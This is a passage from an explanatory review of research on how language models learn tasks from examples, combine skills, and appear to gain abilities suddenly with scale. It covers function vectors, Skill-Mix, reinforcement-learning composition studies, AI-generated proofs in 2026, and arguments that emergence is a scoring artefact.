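When they added this vector to the activation at the last token of another prompt, the model often performed the task. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions that the model could answer with ten proper examples. For the larger Llama model, they used 100 heads.

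| Model | Prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. With the one for translation into French, GPT-J continued "The word "daily" means" with "tous les jours".

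The antonym vector seems to trigger a computation in later layers, since it has little effect when added near the end of the model. It cannot be a fixed offset from each word to its opposite. If adding *v* to "hot" gave "cold", adding it to "cold" would have to give "hot". Adding *v* twice would then return the original word, so 2*v* would be zero and the vector would do nothing.

The vector is also more than a list of likely answers. When the antonym vector is converted into token probabilities, words such as "lesser", "negate" and "destroy" rank highly. Todd and colleagues built a new vector that gave the same top 100 words the same probabilities, but it produced antonyms only 4.8 per cent of the time, compared with 48.2 per cent for the original.

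Adding and subtracting function vectors can sometimes produce a vector for a new task. For example, taking the vector for the capital of the first country in a list, subtracting the one for copying the first item and adding the one for copying the last gives a vector for the capital of the last country. With this vector, GPT-J answered correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when it had ten examples instead. Using the same method to translate the last word into French, it answered correctly only 6 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent with examples.

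### Which heads do the work

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with the heads that carry function vectors in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two groups barely overlap, but heads that score highly as one kind tend to score fairly highly as the other. The researchers therefore removed the strongest heads of one kind while keeping the strongest of the other.

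In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples only about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it much more. But removing induction heads usually had the larger effect on Olsson's measure, which is how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. Much of the apparent conflict arises because "in-context learning" refers both to performing a task from examples and to predicting later text better.

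The two kinds of head may still be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, about when accuracy on the tasks began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of them had started as induction heads, but no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy helps models develop the more complex skill, although some function-vector heads were never induction heads.

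A head's role can also differ between tasks. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some heads sensitive to the examples work against the correct answer. One group of heads did this in one task but supported the correct answer when the task was to give antonyms.

A function vector also depends on the format of the prompt, so it isn't a purely abstract representation of the relation. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) extracted antonym vectors from English examples, French examples and multiple-choice questions. The vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular, although the relation was the same. The paper also built "concept vectors" by adding up the outputs of attention heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format.

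The researchers tested both kinds of vector on Llama 3.1 70B, using a prompt that mixed examples of antonyms and French translations and ended with "salty". The model's most likely answer was the French translation. The table shows how much each vector changed the output.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet" up 56 points | "sweet" up 49 points |
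| French examples | beginnings of French words up | "sweet" up 54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket up 53 points | "sweet" up 35 points |

Concept vectors usually had weaker effects when the formats matched, and they had little effect in prompts without examples. In this model, the top ten heads of each kind did not overlap. The model therefore has a fairly abstract representation of "opposite", but a different representation that is more tied to format contributes most to its answers.

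### Telling hidden tasks apart

Function vectors come from finished models, so they do not show how a model learns to represent tasks. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tracked this learning in a 12-layer transformer. Each prompt contained up to 20 examples, whose input was a list of 16 numbers and whose output was a weighted sum of four of them, plus a little noise. The four hidden tasks differed in which four numbers counted, and the weights were new in every prompt. If a model can identify which numbers count, it can work out the weights from about four examples; otherwise it may need 16.

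At first, the activations for the four tasks overlapped, and the model's errors resembled those of a method that considers all 16 numbers. Then the activations for one task separated from the rest, and the model began to use the faster method for it. The same happened later for the other three tasks. Replacing a prompt's activations in layer 5 with the average for a different task greatly increased the errors, but only if the model had already learned to separate the two tasks. So the model learned to identify a task ("encode") and to apply the right method for it ("decode") at the same time.

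However, models do not always separate tasks. Han and colleagues trained a transformer on four other kinds of regression, and it did well on three of them without clearly separating them. It used many of the same attention heads for all three, probably because one method could solve them all.

The researchers found similar clusters in Llama 3.1 8B. Each task was either to find the first word of a given type in a sentence, such as a noun, or to apply an unnamed logical operation to binary numbers. After one example, the activations for different tasks overlapped. After ten, the activations for nouns and for the operation AND had separated, while those for XOR still overlapped with those for prompts that had no consistent task. The model also tended to do worse on tasks whose activations did not separate.

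Supplying the model with the average activation for the correct task improved performance by about 14 per cent on word types but only 2 per cent on logical operations. Fine-tuning the first ten layers helped more than fine-tuning the last ten, by about 37 per cent on word types and 24 per cent on logical operations. This suggests that the model often failed because it did not recognise the task, even if it could have carried it out.

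### Countries and numbers

The examples in a prompt can also leave out an intermediate step. "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Shanghai," pairs each city with its country's capital, so the answer is Beijing, but the prompt never names the countries. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested whether Gemma-2-27B first identifies the country, as Claude did with Texas, or goes straight from city to capital.

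The researchers recorded the output of two attention heads as the model processed a prompt that paired universities with telephone codes and ended with a Swiss university. They then inserted that output as the model processed a prompt that paired cities with capitals. If the heads carry only the country, the model should now answer "Bern", which is the right answer to neither prompt. In tests of this kind, the predicted answer became the model's first choice more than 40 per cent of the time and was among its top ten at least 73 per cent of the time. Without the intervention, it usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands. Other heads, mostly in deeper layers, represented whether the prompt called for a capital or a code.

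With only two examples in the prompt, the two heads distinguished countries to some extent, but swapping their outputs had little effect on the answer. With 20 examples, swapping them had a strong effect. The examples apparently help the model both identify the country and use it to answer. Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, had a weaker and noisier version of the same mechanism and did much worse on the questions.

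A hidden concept can also be a number. In "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2," the task is to add 4. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on such prompts and averaged its activations for each amount added. The averages lay almost exactly on a straight line, in numerical order.

A country is one of a set of separate alternatives, but a point on this line can fall between two others. Mixing the vectors for "add 1" and "add 10" in a ratio of two to one should therefore give

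(2 × 1 + 1 × 10) ÷ 3 = 4

or "add 4". Mixtures like this did shift the model's answers towards the intermediate amount. When the hidden number was the radius of a circle, the averages formed a smooth curve instead of a line. The small transformers had learned nothing but these tasks, so the order must come from the tasks themselves and not from how people write about numbers.

### Matching, inference and recombination

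Researchers disagree about what a model does when it learns from examples, but simple matching, in which the model finds a similar earlier item and copies what followed it, is a poor general explanation for large models. Matching works when the answer is already in the prompt, as with the numbered lines about months and fruit. Given the prompt "France: Paris. Australia: Canberra. Canada:", however, it would produce "Canberra" or "Paris" instead of "Ottawa". The results of Yin and Steinhardt are also evidence against matching as a general explanation.

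Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the model infers a hidden task from the examples. In mathematical form,

P(answer) = Σ P(answer given the task and question) × P(task given the examples)

where Σ means adding up over all possible tasks. Suppose the only possibilities are "capital" and "largest city", and they start out equally likely. "France: Paris" fits both, so it changes nothing. "Australia: Canberra" rules out "largest city", which would be Sydney, so the model should answer "Ottawa" and not "Toronto". Function vectors and the clusters found by Han and colleagues support this account, since both represent the task separately from the question, and changing them changes the answer.

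Xie and colleagues assume that the model learned a fixed set of text types in training, which does not explain how it performs a task unlike any of them. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, argue that it recombines operations that ordinary text already contains. Writers often apply one operation to several items, for example by listing countries with their capitals. A prompt may look unlike any training document, but the simplest way to produce it is still to repeat one operation on different items, so an ideal predictor will predict that the pattern continues.

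They prove that if such a predictor answers after each example in turn, its total number of errors over *n* questions is on average at most

constant × (*R*<sub>n</sub> + *D*)

Here *D* is the number of steps needed to describe the task in terms of known operations, and *R*<sub>n</sub> measures the complexity added by repeating the task *n* times. If *R*<sub>n</sub> stops growing, the total has a ceiling. For instance, with a ceiling of 6, the error rate could be at most one half over 12 questions and one tenth over 60. A task with a longer description may need more examples.

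Real models are not ideal predictors, so Hahn and Goyal trained transformers of up to 85 million parameters on different kinds of artificial text. Models trained on text from five fixed sources, following the design of Xie and colleagues, failed the tests. Models trained on lists of inputs and outputs learned only to apply a single function. Models trained on text generated by small programs that combined functions with loops and conditions were nearly perfect on simple tasks and did better than chance on harder ones. They could also combine two functions that had never appeared in the same training document.

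This is good evidence that composed text helps small models learn from examples. It is consistent with the idea that the model infers a hidden process, which Hahn and Goyal assume, as do Xie and colleagues. The two groups differ over how many tasks the model can consider. The experiment with countries favours Hahn and Goyal's more flexible version, since Gemma combined two steps that the prompt never stated.

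Attention may be how a model carries out the inference. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, extracted a separate vector *v*<sub>i</sub> from each example in a prompt and found that the function vector for the whole prompt is roughly a weighted sum:

*v* ≈ *w*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*v*<sub>n</sub>

In ordinary prompts, the heads tended to attend more to later examples. When two thirds of the examples fitted more than one task, the heads attended more to those that fitted only one. In the prompt about capitals, they would give "Australia: Canberra" more weight than "France: Paris". This preference grew stronger when the examples could exchange information through attention, and it disappeared when the researchers replaced the ambiguous examples' keys with keys from unambiguous ones. The heads match queries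 with keys, as induction heads do, but here the match selects the examples that best reveal the task.

Adding a single vector probably cannot convey every task. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) cites a proof that vectors used in this way can represent only rank-one mappings, a mathematically simple class. Some newer methods therefore compute a different vector for each question.

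## Combining several skills at once

Most writing calls for several skills at once. A letter of complaint, for instance, may have to put events in order, apply a rule and stay polite. The number of possible combinations grows so fast with the number of skills that no training text could contain them all. A model that handles combinations it never saw in training is doing more than repeating its training text, even if it learned each skill from examples.

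### The Skill-Mix test

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests how well a model combines language skills. It uses 101 skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. The skills include metaphor, red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question) and modus ponens (arguing from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"). Each question draws *k* skills and one topic at random, and the model must write at most *k* − 1 sentences on the topic that together show all *k* skills. The prompt defines each skill and gives an example, so the difficulty lies mainly in combining them.

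In one test, GPT-4 had to write three sentences on duelling that showed metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is true of most members of a group). It wrote as a boastful duellist who calls the fight a "dance with steel" and thinks victory is as certain as the fall of a dropped object. The duellist claims to be nimble because most renowned duellists are, and says only uneven ground could explain a defeat. When the researchers tried some four-skill questions themselves, each took them more than seven minutes.

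A text could earn *k* + 3 points, one for each of the *k* skills and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. GPT-4 graded every text three times, and the majority decided each point. Each model wrote three texts per question, and only the best one counted. The table shows how often that text earned full marks. Under the strict rules, a text earned no point for a skill it mentioned by name, and questions involving any of the 17 most common skills did not count.

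| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, strict rules | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |

The grades are rough. Llama 2 70B gave higher grades than GPT-4 did, especially to other Llama models. Human graders were no more reliable, since their grades differed more from one another than their average differed from GPT-4's grade. These models are now old, and their scores matter mainly because Yu and colleagues based an argument on them.

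### Too many combinations to memorise

From a list of 1,000 skills, the number of ways to choose four is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997) ÷ (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 41 billion

With 100 topics, that makes about 4 trillion different questions. It seems impossible for a training text to contain an example of each.

Counting alone does not settle the matter for the list that Yu and colleagues used. Without the 17 common skills, it yields about 3 billion combinations of five skills and a topic, while RedPajama, a public collection of training text, has up to 50 billion sentences. The argument depends on how rarely five uncommon skills and an uncommon topic come together. If skills and topics occur independently, the share of combinations that appear in the training text is at most

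*p*<sub>s</sub><sup>*k*</sup> × *p*<sub>t</sub> × *L*

where *p*<sub>s</sub> is the average frequency of a skill, *p*<sub>t</sub> that of a topic and *L* the number of sentences. Yu and colleagues estimated from RedPajama that *p*<sub>s</sub> is at most 0.0144 and *p*<sub>t</sub> at most 0.0022. For five skills, this gives

0.0144<sup>5</sup> × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07

At most 7 per cent of the combinations had therefore appeared in training, but GPT-4 earned full marks on 12 per cent. Even if it succeeded on every combination it had seen, more than a third of its successes must have been on new combinations. For six skills, at most 0.1 per cent had appeared in training and GPT-4 earned full marks on 8 per cent, so nearly all its successes must have been on new combinations.

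The argument is weakest in its assumption that skills occur independently. Skills that suit the same kind of writing, such as several rhetorical devices, probably appear together more often than chance would suggest, and the researchers could check this only for pairs. OpenAI also did not publish GPT-4's training text, which may be much larger than RedPajama. In a later estimate for a text of 2 trillion tokens, the limit for five skills was 11 per cent, which leaves almost no margin below GPT-4's score. The result for six skills is safer because a text 50 times as large as RedPajama would raise the limit only to about 5 per cent, compared with a score of 8 per cent. However, that score comes from at most 100 questions.

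### A theory of how combinations arise

Skill-Mix grew out of a theory proposed in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) to explain why models that predict text better should also combine skills better. The theory represents language as a graph with skills on one side and short pieces of text on the other. A line joins each text to every skill that a reader needs to understand it. For example, to understand "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," a reader has to work out who "they" are, understand "because" and know something about councils and demonstrations.

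The theory then connects the prediction penalty to competence. A human reader is certain that the councilmen feared violence and would incur no penalty. A model that considers the councilmen and the demonstrators equally likely incurs a penalty of one bit. Arora and Goyal call this avoidable penalty excess entropy, and they assume that a model's average penalty on multiple-choice questions about a text closely follows its excess entropy.

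This explains how a small drop in the overall penalty can bring a large gain in competence. According to one well-known scaling law, the average penalty of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens is

1.61 + 406.4/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>

in units of about 1.44 bits. The 1.61 is the part that no model can avoid, because writers can continue a text in many ways. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the total is 1.86. Multiplying both numbers by ten lowers it only to 1.73, but the avoidable part falls by half, from 0.25 to 0.12.

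Fewer mistakes overall do not guarantee competence at each skill. If a model makes mistakes on 5 per cent of texts, those could include every text that requires irony. Arora and Goyal show that this cannot happen to many skills at once if each text requires *k* skills drawn at random. Suppose the model makes mistakes on a fraction θ of texts. Then all but a fraction α of the skills have an error rate of at most βθ, provided that

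*k*θ*D* > *H*

where

*H* = −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ)

*D* = αβ log₂ β + (1 − αβ) log₂((1 − αβ)/(1 − α))

*H* reflects the number of ways the mistakes could fall on the texts. *D*, which here no longer means training tokens, reflects how unlikely any one of those ways is to overload so many skills. If overloading is unlikely enough, none of the possible arrangements will do it. With eight skills per text and mistakes on 5 per cent of texts, setting α to 0.2 and β to 3.3 makes the left side 0.287 and the right side 0.286. At least 80 per cent of the skills therefore have an error rate of at most 16.5 per cent (3.3 × 5 per cent).

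To extend this to pairs of skills, Arora and Goyal join the texts two at a time. Each joined text requires 16 skills, which form eight random pairs, and a model makes mistakes on joined texts at most twice as often as on single texts. If a model ten times larger makes half as many mistakes, it makes them on joined texts no more often than the smaller model did on single texts. The same calculation then applies with pairs in place of skills, so the larger model is guaranteed to be as good at pairs as the smaller one was at single skills. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to sets of four, and a third to sets of eight.

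There are about 10<sup>32</sup> ways to fill eight places from a list of 10,000 skills, but a large training text has only about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens. A model that is competent at most sets of eight skills must therefore be competent at sets that do not appear in its training text.

### What the theory assumes

The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that skills are drawn at random. In real texts, some skills occur together more often than others, since a proof is likely to need several kinds of logic and unlikely to need sarcasm. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as science and news, but still draw skills at random within each cluster. If some skills hardly ever occur together, a model could be bad at combining them without a noticeable increase in its overall loss, and the guarantee would not cover those combinations. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal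 Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) more realistically arranges skills in levels with prerequisites, but it also links the skills within a level at random.

The theory also assumes that models predict new text well, because the scaling law describes their penalty on text outside the training set. If new text constantly mixes skills in new ways, a model with a low penalty on it must be able to handle new mixtures. Arora and Goyal show that competence at combinations follows from what researchers already observe, but they don't explain how a model achieves it. They present this as an advantage, since they don't have to define what it means to combine skills.

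Skill-Mix is only a rough check on the theory, because it requires a model to write, whereas the theory defines competence as answering questions about existing text. The theory implies that a tenfold increase in scale should about double the number of skills a model can combine. The researchers judged from the scores that Llama 2's performance dropped off at two skills for the 7-billion-parameter version and at three for the 70-billion-parameter version. That is less than double, but Meta trained both versions on the same text, so only the number of parameters increased, while the scaling law also depends on the amount of training data.

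### Learning to combine from examples

A model might also learn to combine skills from a small set of examples. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two smaller models on nearly 14,000 texts written by GPT-4, each of which showed one, two or three skills and had earned full marks. The texts with two or three skills drew only on a group of 53 literary and rhetorical skills. The other 48 skills, which included logic, common sense and understanding what other people think, appeared only in texts that showed a single skill. The table shows how often the models earned full marks when they had to combine skills from this second group.

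| Model | Fine-tuning texts | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | none | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 2 13B | one skill each | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 2 13B | one to three skills | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | none | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | one skill each | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | one to three skills | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

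The texts with one skill each served as a control. Training on them raised Llama's score on single skills from 46 to 87 per cent but barely helped it combine three, so improving the individual skills was not enough. The models trained on combinations also got better at combining four and five skills, although their training texts combined at most three. Arora and Goyal's theory does not cover this, because it assumes that a model can combine no more skills than its training texts do.

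Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills. The models may have learned only to fit several devices into a few sentences, which helps on this test but perhaps with little else. Grader bias is a less likely explanation, because the same pattern appeared when Claude 3 Opus graded the texts instead of GPT-4.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything

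Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model can learn to combine skills through reinforcement learning, which scores its answers without showing it how to produce them. The skills were functions that transform strings of letters. For instance, *f* might reverse a string and *g* might double each letter, so that *f* turns "cat" into "tac" and *g* turns "tac" into "ttaacc". The model first learned the functions separately. Reinforcement learning on combinations such as *g*(*f*(*x*)) then taught it to apply pairs it had not practised and chains of more than two functions.

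The ability to combine functions also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. Practice on combinations was essential. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model excellent at those functions, but it still failed to combine them.

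Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, take the opposite view. They argue that such training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions that it could already produce. Their measure is pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. (Here *k* counts attempts, not skills.) If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

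1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving each problem solves about 1 per cent of them with one attempt at each, but about 92 per cent with 256 attempts. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest stays at 50 per cent however many attempts it gets. The first model can therefore solve more problems given enough attempts, although the second is far more useful.

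Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. After reinforcement learning, models did better than the originals with one attempt, but the originals overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the original model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school math problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, let models solve problems they could not solve before.

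Yuan and colleagues reply that this comparison is informative only where the original model rarely succeeds. The two findings can also be reconciled. If a model gets each step of an eight-step chain right half of the time, it completes the chain in one of every 256 attempts on average, and has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. It can therefore often solve the problem as measured by pass@256, but learning to solve it reliably is still a gain in ability for practical purposes.

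Most of the newer evidence supports practising combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematics problems so that the answer to one was needed for the next. Models that practised on two-part problems did better on three-part ones than models that practised on the original problems. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69 per cent instead of 40, and one with 30 billion scored 78 per cent instead of 58. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), fine-tuned models answered only 4.8 per cent of unfamiliar chains of operations correctly. Reinforcement learning on single operations raised this to 14.8 per cent, and reinforcement learning on chains raised it to 42.6 per cent.

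The main disagreement in 2026 is over whether reinforcement learning can create the ability to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with arithmetic problems in which each part depends on the one before. When the fine-tuning data included two-part problems, reinforcement learning improved results on problems with three to five parts. When the data contained only single-part problems, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could solve each part. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with the results of Yuan and colleagues. One possible reason is that their model had already learned something about combining operations in pretraining. In that case, reinforcement learning extends the ability to combine skills but does not create it, which is close to what Yue and colleagues believe.

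How skills are combined also affects how hard the combination is to learn. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a game in which a model has to reach a target using given numbers. Models learned balanced expressions such as (8 − 2) × (3 + 1), where each half is a small separate task, before they learned deeply nested ones. The models still had trouble with expressions nested on the right, such as 8 − (2 × (3 − 1)).

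*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested a model on writing programs that simulate bouncing objects. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate from almost zero to between 60 and 70 per cent on some new combinations, such as a rotating box that also moves. In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, gains on separate mathematical skills did not reliably carry over to problems that required two of them. The results may differ because two pieces of a simulation can be merged with little change, whereas combining two mathematical methods often requires a new step to connect them. In both studies, models almost always failed when a problem required a new kind of solution.

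### Skipping the intermediate result

The models in these experiments could write out their steps. When models have to answer immediately, they may not work through the steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave models ten examples of a two-step task and then a new question. One task was to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". Another was to give the birth year of a film's director.

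As with the two-fact questions about Dallas and Scarlett Johansson, models often failed to combine two steps that they could do separately. Llama 3 3B failed on between 20 and 100 per cent of such questions, depending on the task. On four of the tasks, the failure rate fell from 72 per cent for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39 per cent for the largest, but the last sixfold increase in size made no difference. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, failed 18 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-4o.

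The researchers then looked at the questions Llama answered correctly and converted the activations in each layer into words. In the Spanish task, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. In the film task, the director's name never appeared, yet the model gave the right year. The model was only slightly more accurate on tasks where the intermediate result appeared. An intervention supported the distinction between the two kinds of processing, so the difference does not seem to be merely a failure to read the activations.

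Whether the model computed an intermediate result or went directly to the answer depended largely on how it represented the words. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether adding one fixed vector to the representation of the input would approximately produce the representation of the final answer. The better this worked for a task, the fewer signs there were of an intermediate result, which suggests that the model tends to use a direct path when it has one. This relationship accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation between tasks. The researchers did not exclude questions whose first and last items appear together in documents, so some of these direct paths may be memorised shortcuts.

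### From multiplication to open problems

*Faith and Fate* (2023) explored the limits of transformers' ability to combine steps, using whole-number multiplication and a dynamic programming puzzle, in which the best overall choice depends on many smaller ones. Long chains of steps are hard even for a model that can do each step. Multiplying two five-digit numbers on paper takes 25 single-digit products. A model that gets each product right 98 per cent of the time would get all 25 right only about 60 per cent of the time, before any adding or carrying.

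By the autumn of 2026, models were completing far longer chains. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient method can give even a slightly better approximation than the standard one unless P = NP. The proof comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean version of that proof has 17.4 million lines, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

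These results refute the idea that transformers can never combine steps reliably enough to solve hard problems. They are consistent with the finding that errors build up over many steps, because a model that can write out its work, test each step and try again does not need to get a long chain right in one pass.

They are also much better evidence of novelty than Skill-Mix. Nobody had to estimate whether the proofs were in the training text, because no proof of these statements existed. Novelty was harder to judge a year earlier, when GPT-5 suggested a function that solved a problem in a proof Aaronson was working on. In *The QMA Singularity* (2025), he called the idea clever but accepted that the model might have seen something similar in training.

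A new proof could still consist entirely of familiar methods in a new order. Some of the problems were close to a solution. Aaronson mentions that colleagues had been closing in on one about the limits of simple quantum circuits. *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), a Quanta Magazine article, reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

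The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture appears to combine a familiar strategy, built on codes and tests, with a central object that nobody had used before. Proofs in this area often rely on a code, a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a few random checks can reveal errors. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read this one on the night of its release. She recognised neither of the usual codes and wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She also complained that it cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied.

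Other results support the same conclusion. The new method for multiplying matrices takes a completely different approach from earlier record-holders. The answer to a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007 was the opposite of what most experts had expected. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs establish different bounds on the size of the calculation required, so they are probably not versions of one existing argument.

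It is too early to judge how much of this is invention and how much is recombination. When Aaronson wrote in October, hardly anyone had understood any of the 372 proofs. Moshkovitz was giving a first impression of a paper so badly written that she needed an AI model's help to read it. An object that looks alien to an expert may be a combination of known constructions from another field. Still, the best systems have passed the limit of the 2025 models that could merge parts of a simulation but almost always failed when a problem needed a new kind of solution.

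## Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Sometimes all the small models in a family fail at a task that a larger one does well. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called these abilities emergent in the narrow sense that nobody could predict them by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores.

Arithmetic is a clear example. On a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score jumped. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion parameters. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters for four- and five-digit sums.

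A model's failure at a task can therefore mislead people about how a larger one will perform. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and no major change in design, later beat chance on the same test.

The size at which an ability appears also depends on how researchers train and test the model. Fine-tuning LaMDA models to write out their working helped with eight-digit addition in models as small as 40 million parameters. Wei and colleagues therefore do not claim that any ability requires a particular size.

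### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. An arithmetic benchmark usually gives a point only if every digit is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets an answer of *L* tokens entirely right with probability

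*p*<sup>*L*</sup>

The same formula applies to a task with several steps. The table shows what happens with ten steps.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising the accuracy per step from 50 to 80 per cent adds only 11 points to the final score, while raising it from 80 to 99 per cent adds nearly 80 points. If five models in a family had these accuracies, the smallest would seem unable to do the task and the ability would seem to appear late and suddenly, even though the middle column shows steady progress.

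Small tests make the jump look even sharper. On a test of 100 questions, the model with 50 per cent accuracy per step would score exactly zero about nine times out of ten.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps turned into gradual improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

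Multiple-choice tests don't require long answers, but they can still produce jumps because a small change in probability can change which option a model picks. Suppose a question has two options, and the probability a model gives to the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The model's mark on that question goes from 0 to 1, while its Brier score, which here is the squared gap between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. If the probability crosses 0.5 on many questions at about the same model size, the average mark jumps too.

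These two kinds of scoring account for more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice scores had jumped, rescored the same outputs with the Brier score, and found no jumps. They could also create jumps by changing the scoring. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually with size, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when success required classifying several images in a row correctly.

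Chance may have contributed too. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about 10 families of models, BIG-Bench allows some 88,000 combinations, and a few would probably show a jump even if no ability had appeared suddenly.

### What scoring leaves unexplained

The scoring argument shows that a sharp bend in a benchmark curve can appear without any abrupt change inside the models. The bend can still matter in practice, because someone who needs a sum can't use an answer with one wrong digit. The argument also doesn't explain why models get better at the individual steps.

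Wei and colleagues had considered the argument themselves. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the prediction penalty on the right answer fell as small models got larger, even while their scores stayed flat. They still called strict scoring "at best an incomplete explanation", partly because it does not explain why the intermediate steps become better than random.

Some jumps also remain when performance is measured differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested copies of models, saved at different points in training, on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the right choice and the Brier score all began to improve when the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The last two measures are continuous, so this result contradicts the idea that a continuous measure always removes the jump.

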